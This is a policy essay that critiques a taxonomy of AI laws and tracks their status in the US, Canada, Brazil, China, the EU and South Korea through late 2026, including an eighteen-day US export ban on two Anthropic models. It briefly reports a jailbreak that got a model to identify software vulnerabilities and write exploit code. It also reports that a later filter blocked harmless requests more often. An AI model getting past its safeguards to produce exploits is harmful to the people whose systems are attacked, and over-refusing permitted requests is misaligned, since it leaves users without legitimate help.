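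The account is plausible, but the evidence shows unequal access, not capture. To show capture, the authors would need to identify a provision that industry requested, that lawmakers adopted and that harmed the public. Their Brazilian example comes closer, because Google was accused of using its search engine to promote criticism of Bill 2630. But that bill was about online disinformation and was separate from the AI bill.

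The American reporting threshold shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. The authors write that it was slightly above the most advanced models then available, which is the pattern they warn about. But a rule meant to give the government early notice of more powerful models also has to look beyond existing ones. The threshold is consistent with both explanations, though a record of who proposed it and why might show which is right.

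This is a good argument for their first remedy, disclosure. They want governments to publish who was consulted, the ratio of public to private contributions, and how those contributions changed the law. The last item matters most and is the hardest to produce, because a drafter may have several reasons for changing a clause. Their other remedy is to fund civil society groups so they can learn the technical side of AI governance and spend time on consultations and standards work. They don't say who should provide the money, which matters because a group that depends on a ministry may hesitate to criticise that ministry's bill.

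Brazil has since produced part of such a record. The Chamber of Deputies' special committee on AI held 12 public hearings on the bill between May 20 and September 30, 2025. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) catalogued what outside participants said from the second hearing on. Once there is a final text, researchers can compare it with these contributions, though they still won't be able to see what was said in private meetings.

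### Does China show that regulation is harmless?

The authors use China to argue that strict regulation and cutting-edge innovation can coexist. China has demanding rules for generative AI, and it also has DeepSeek, a leading developer of AI models, and a large number of AI patents. The authors add that China's rules may serve aims, such as the censorship of dissent, that other countries would reject.

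The conclusion follows if it means only that the two can exist together, since one example is enough to show that. But the example does not show that the rules did China no harm. Chinese companies might have released better products, or released them sooner, without security assessments. China also has a huge domestic market, many skilled engineers and strong state support for AI, any of which could outweigh any harm from regulation. To estimate that harm, a researcher would need to compare similar companies under different rules, or the same companies before and after a rule changed.

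China is also an imperfect test because its Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a model and experiment with it before most of the duties begin. The measures' success or failure is therefore weak evidence of how a law restricting training would work. And patents are a rough measure of innovation, because companies can file many for minor inventions.

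### The five laws in December 2026

The **American order** lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Executive Order 14179, which Coringrato credits with the revocation, came three days later and set out the new administration's own policy. Revoking Biden's order also ended the duty to report large training runs. A 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary oversight instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

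**Canada's bill** died on January 6, 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending the session and cancelling unfinished government bills. The government elected that April appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. No new AI statute replaced the bill at that point. Companies were left with existing privacy law and a voluntary code on generative AI, which the government had introduced in September 2023 as a stopgap until the bill passed. In July 2025, Coringrato still described the bill as pending.

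Brazil's bill has moved slowly. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on March 17, 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. The deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Agreement matters because the bill must go back to the Senate if the deputies change it.

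By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that on October 1 the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Little time remains this year. Motta has called three weeks of intensive voting before the recess due on December 23, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities, according to Grandi's *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (2026). Newly elected deputies take their seats on February 1.

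The bill's enforcement system is also unsettled. The paper's classification of Brazil is based on the SIA, a network of regulators that a separate government bill would create (Jornal Empresas e Negócios, May 2026). Congress could therefore pass the duties and the enforcement system at different times, or change one without the other.

**China** has added to its rules. Since September 2025, separate measures have required providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for stronger ethical rules and risk monitoring. The paper's description of China as having strict ex ante rules still fits, but the Interim Measures now cover a smaller share of what a Chinese AI company has to do.

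The **EU's AI Act** remains law, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, has delayed its most demanding duties, the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for sensitive uses had been due to start on August 2, 2026.

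The same amendment also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, and that ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose AI models began in 2025. But the "high" grade for ex ante duties rests largely on the checks for high-risk systems, which nobody has to carry out yet. The taxonomy lists the AI Act as adopted but doesn't show that its central part only starts to apply in December 2027.

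### Can the taxonomy "resist time and political change"?

Alanoca and her co-authors claim that their taxonomy can "resist time and political change". The claim is reasonable for the metrics, because anyone can still ask whether a law has criminal penalties or applies across sectors. It is weak for the codings, the entries that describe each law, because each entry describes one version of a text on one date. When the paper appeared, the American order was no longer in force and the Canadian bill had died. The authors recorded both facts, but their main text still counts the United States among the jurisdictions that had adopted a framework and lists Canada's bill as under consideration.

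South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, is a useful test because the authors mention it as one of the new frameworks that make a lasting taxonomy necessary. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on high-impact AI, which includes systems used in hiring, lending and health care. They must also label generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems and of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

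Most of the metrics describe this law well. It is new, in force and mainly horizontal. It covers both uses and technology, and it relies mostly on ex ante duties, which an existing ministry enforces. The sanctions metric is useful as long as the entry gives the amount, since a "yes" alone would not distinguish a $20,000 fine from one of 7% of worldwide turnover.

But the taxonomy would miss a large part of South Korea's act, because none of the eleven metrics covers what a law does to promote AI. The act provides for support to research, data centres and start-ups, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe South Korea as combining a comprehensive AI statute with development policy. The omission matters little for the EU's AI Act, but it matters a good deal for a country that wants one statute to both build an industry and restrain it.

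The status metric also records whether lawmakers have adopted a law, but it has no standard way to show that a president has revoked an order, that a legislature has amended an act, or that a duty starts years after adoption. The authors noted the American revocation in free text, which works for five laws but would be hard to search or count across fifty. Separate dates for adoption, application, amendment and repeal would solve most of the problem, as would a clear cut-off date for every entry. Prabhakar and colleagues use August 15, 2026 as the cut-off for their own comparison of eight jurisdictions.

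## Is the United States really leaving AI unregulated?

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he left the taxonomy without an American law in force to describe. In *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*, an opinion article published in the Guardian in October 2025, Alanoca and Lévesque argued that the United States was still regulating AI. Maroussia Lévesque, a doctoral researcher at Harvard Law School, did not co-write the taxonomy paper, but Alanoca's team cited her work in it and thanked her for her help.

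Alanoca and Lévesque dispute American politicians' claims to be taking a hands-off approach to AI. Vice President JD Vance called for AI policy with a "deregulatory flavor", Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the administration's AI action plan warned against smothering the technology in bureaucracy. They accept that the federal government mostly leaves chatbots and image generators alone, but argue that it intervenes heavily in the components these products depend on. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips on national security grounds. It also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Trump has sought deals over chips with countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Alanoca and Lévesque summarise the policy as "light touch at the surface,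 iron grip at the core". They think people miss it partly because the rules have titles like "Implementation of Additional Export Controls", which don't mention AI.

### The AI stack and the three waves

The argument depends on the idea of an AI stack, the layers that an AI product needs to work. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is an application, the layer that people see. It sends each CV to a model trained by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre.

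Governments can step in at any of these layers. The EU's AI Act covers the ranking program because it classes hiring as a high-risk use. China makes providers register generative models before offering them to the public. The Trump administration has leased out federal land and sped up permits for data centres, according to Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, who chaired its panel discussion *One Year Later* (2026). The United States also decides which countries can buy the most advanced chips.

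Alanoca and Lévesque divide AI rules into three waves. The first, in places such as the EU, focused on AI applications and addressed harms to society, including discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage. The second, in the United States and China, is meant to protect national security by preserving military advantage and stopping malicious actors from using AI to obtain nuclear weapons or spread fake news. In the third, which they see emerging now, countries address both concerns together.

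The waves work better as a list of motives than as a history. China issued its rules on deepfakes in 2022, and the Biden administration introduced its main chip controls that October, but the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024. The AI Act also belongs to two waves. The article uses it as the main example of the first, but *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, by Alanoca and her co-authors, classifies it as a hybrid of application-focused and technology-focused rules, the approach the article assigns to the third.

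### Does the hybrid approach work better?

Alanoca and Lévesque write that "our research" shows this hybrid approach "works better", because it breaks down silos and avoids duplication. They most likely mean the taxonomy paper, which doesn't support the claim. Alanoca's team compared legal texts and didn't measure whether hybrid laws led to fewer unfair hiring decisions, fewer security incidents or lower costs for companies. They could hardly have measured this, because two of the three hybrid texts were bills and most of the third hadn't taken effect yet.

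In the paper itself they were more careful, writing that hybrid approaches "tend to be more flexible and comprehensive". A law that covers both uses and types of technology is more comprehensive almost by definition, because it covers more than a law limited to one of them. But "works better" is a claim about results, and they wrote that the effectiveness of the European and Brazilian models remained to be tested.

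The point about duplication could be wrong. A company that builds its own general-purpose model and sells a hiring tool based on it would have one set of duties for the model and another for the tool. Alanoca and her co-authors also warn that European regulators must clarify how the AI Act fits with other technology laws to avoid fragmented enforcement. A hybrid law might still be the best choice for a country worried about both discrimination and cyberattacks, but nobody has shown this yet.

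### Two meanings of "regulation"

In the taxonomy paper, Alanoca and her co-authors object to stretching the term "AI regulation" to cover voluntary guidance. Five months later, Alanoca and Lévesque themselves extended the term to export controls and trade policy.

The two uses are easier to reconcile than they look, at least for export controls. The paper defines regulation as a specific, enforceable rule that a government agency creates to implement a law. A chip export rule fits this definition well, because the Commerce Department writes it under a statute and can penalise companies that break it. It arguably fits better than Executive Order 14110, which set no penalties of its own. The taxonomy leaves out the chip rules because the team coded one text for each jurisdiction and chose the executive order for the United States.

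Trade policy is harder to count as regulation. An agreement to supply chips to the Emirates sets terms for one buyer and creates no general rule. It would be clearer to keep "regulation" for binding rules and to call deals, subsidies and share purchases intervention or industrial policy. This change would barely weaken Alanoca and Lévesque's argument, because their main point is that the government has not stepped back.

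A more serious objection is that chip controls don't protect the public from harmful applications. Restrictions on selling chips to China don't help an applicant whom the ranking program wrongly rejects. Someone who reads that the United States "is regulating AI" might assume that the rules protect job applicants too.

The authors are aware of this gap and use it in their argument. They write that a hands-off approach to societal harms is hard to justify when the government so readily intervenes on chips. This is a fair reply to anyone who opposes AI rules on principle, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks military rivalry calls for new controls while existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection can deal with hiring software. To answer that person, the authors would need evidence that the existing laws are failing.

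### Nelson's version of the argument

Alondra Nelson, who helped run the White House science office under Biden, made a similar case in January 2026 in "The mirage of AI deregulation", an essay for the journal Science. She argued that the Trump administration had rearranged AI regulation, not removed it. On the Data & Society panel a week later, she said it had weakened the agencies that used to look into fraud, monopoly and job discrimination involving AI. Meanwhile, it was steering the industry by buying a stake in the chipmaker Intel, controlling exports, restricting visas, choosing which research to fund and trying to block state laws. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, describes some of the same activity as industrial policy.

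Alanoca and Lévesque focus on which layer of the AI stack the government controls, whereas Nelson focuses more on how it makes decisions. An agency that writes a formal rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and defend the rule if sued. Officials who buy shares in a company or negotiate a trade deal can skip most of this. Nelson fears that people who believe the government has withdrawn will stop watching what it does. The dispute over the word "regulation" therefore matters in practice, a point the Guardian article only touches on in its call for transparency.

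Some of her evidence is weaker. Every administration decides which research to fund, so funding decisions alone don't show that anything has been rearranged. She also said the administration was intervening in AI more aggressively than any administration in the last generation had intervened in any policy area, but she offered no way to measure this.

### The fight over state laws

The federal government regulates AI lightly, but the states do regulate its applications. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI, follow a protocol when a user mentions suicide and remind minors to take breaks, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* Users can also sue.

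On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. According to *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025), he said AI companies needed a central source of approval. Hendrix's guest, the law professor Olivier Sylvain, had already predicted that the order would fail in court.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a compromise draft bill in the House of Representatives. It would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of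 advanced AI. The dispute continued at the end of November. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the December order, maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Nelson counts the attempts to override state laws as federal control. In one sense they are, since they move power from the states to Washington. But if the December order achieved its aim, chatbot users would lose protections, which is deregulation in the ordinary sense. The House draft fits the Guardian article better because it would create federal duties for companies that develop models. Under the wording Law360 quotes, California's chatbot law might survive, since that law governs a use of AI rather than model development.

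### Eighteen days of export controls on Claude

The government took a much more drastic step on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter containing the order as 5:21pm. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

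Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 26 the department let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On June 30, after eighteen days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models.

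#### Was the order legal?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security, a site on national security law. It had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal basis plausible, but he wrote before the letter's text became public.

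After Bloomberg published the letter, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, raised stronger doubts. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what those uses were. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

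Even if both provisions apply, it is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights or source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, makes the general point that export law developed around things that cross borders, whereas with a hosted model only the capability crosses them.

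The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law went so far. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which ended the ban but did not settle what counts as an export.

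#### Was it justified?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the order. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's claim that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they are right, speed mattered, because months of public consultation would have left a dangerous tool online.

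Anthropic gives a very different account. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers who have the report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order did not come from a transparent process with clear rules.

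James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that the ban did nothing about the flaws in commercial software that make hacking possible, and that officials should have released some of their evidence if they had any. The order also shut out foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. The critics have the better case on the public evidence, though that could change if the government published its evidence.

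#### What the ban means for the Guardian article

The ban is stronger evidence for Alanoca and Lévesque's argument than anything they could cite in October 2025. With one letter, the federal government took offline a product that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. The ban also shows a weakness in their image of a surface and a core. A government that can switch off a model can also switch off every application that depends on it, so tight control of the core must affect the surface too.

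"Iron grip" suggests a steadier policy than the one the United States has followed. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's rule on model weights in May 2025, then thirteen months later restricted access to a running model. It also approved limited sales of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that Canadians couldn't use Anthropic's models while the chips used to make such models could reach China through loopholes. McGuire is comparing Trump's policy with one he worked on, but the inconsistency is real. It doesn't refute the claim that the government intervenes, because deciding whom to exempt is also a form of control.

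Official policy on new models is still soft law. Ten days before the ban, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release and expressly disclaimed any licensing system. McGuire thinks the ban made the review mandatory in practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company will probably treat such a request as an order after seeing a competitor lose its best product for eighteen days.

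### Can countries cooperate on rules that one of them denies having?

Alanoca and Lévesque argue that no global framework for AI can succeed while the country with the largest AI laboratories maintains the illusion that it doesn't regulate AI. If countries regulate different layers for different reasons, negotiators need to know what each country already controls. An agreement that covered only applications would leave out the layers where American rules are strictest.

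The taxonomy paper raises a related concern about legal interoperability, the ability of different legal systems to work together. If the EU and Brazil both require similar risk assessments for hiring software, a company might be able to prepare one assessment for both. But if one country regulates the software and another regulates the chips, they have no common duty to align. Alanoca and her co-authors worry that such differences will fragment international coordination, and they intend the taxonomy's shared vocabulary to help.

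But foreign governments already know which chips they can't buy, so the illusion that the United States leaves AI unregulated probably misleads American voters more than it misleads diplomats. Dropping the illusion wouldn't remove the conflict of interest either. The United States uses chip controls to keep China behind, and China won't accept them just because American officials start calling them regulation. The authors describe recognizing the full range of controls as only a first step, and it could hardly be more than that.

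Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* during the June ban that people outside the United States now had to choose between American models they could lose at any moment and domestic or open models, many of them Chinese, that were a step behind. He expected some countries to prefer independence even with weaker technology, which would fragment the AI world further.

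Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the day after the ban and promised access without borders, and that Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Models take longer than a day to build, so the ban can have influenced only the timing and the marketing, but both companies evidently thought that customers were worried. The United States was using its power openly in this case, and foreign users were alarmed that it could do so overnight, without published standards. They would find it little easier to cooperate with an American government that admitted to regulating AI but kept acting this way.
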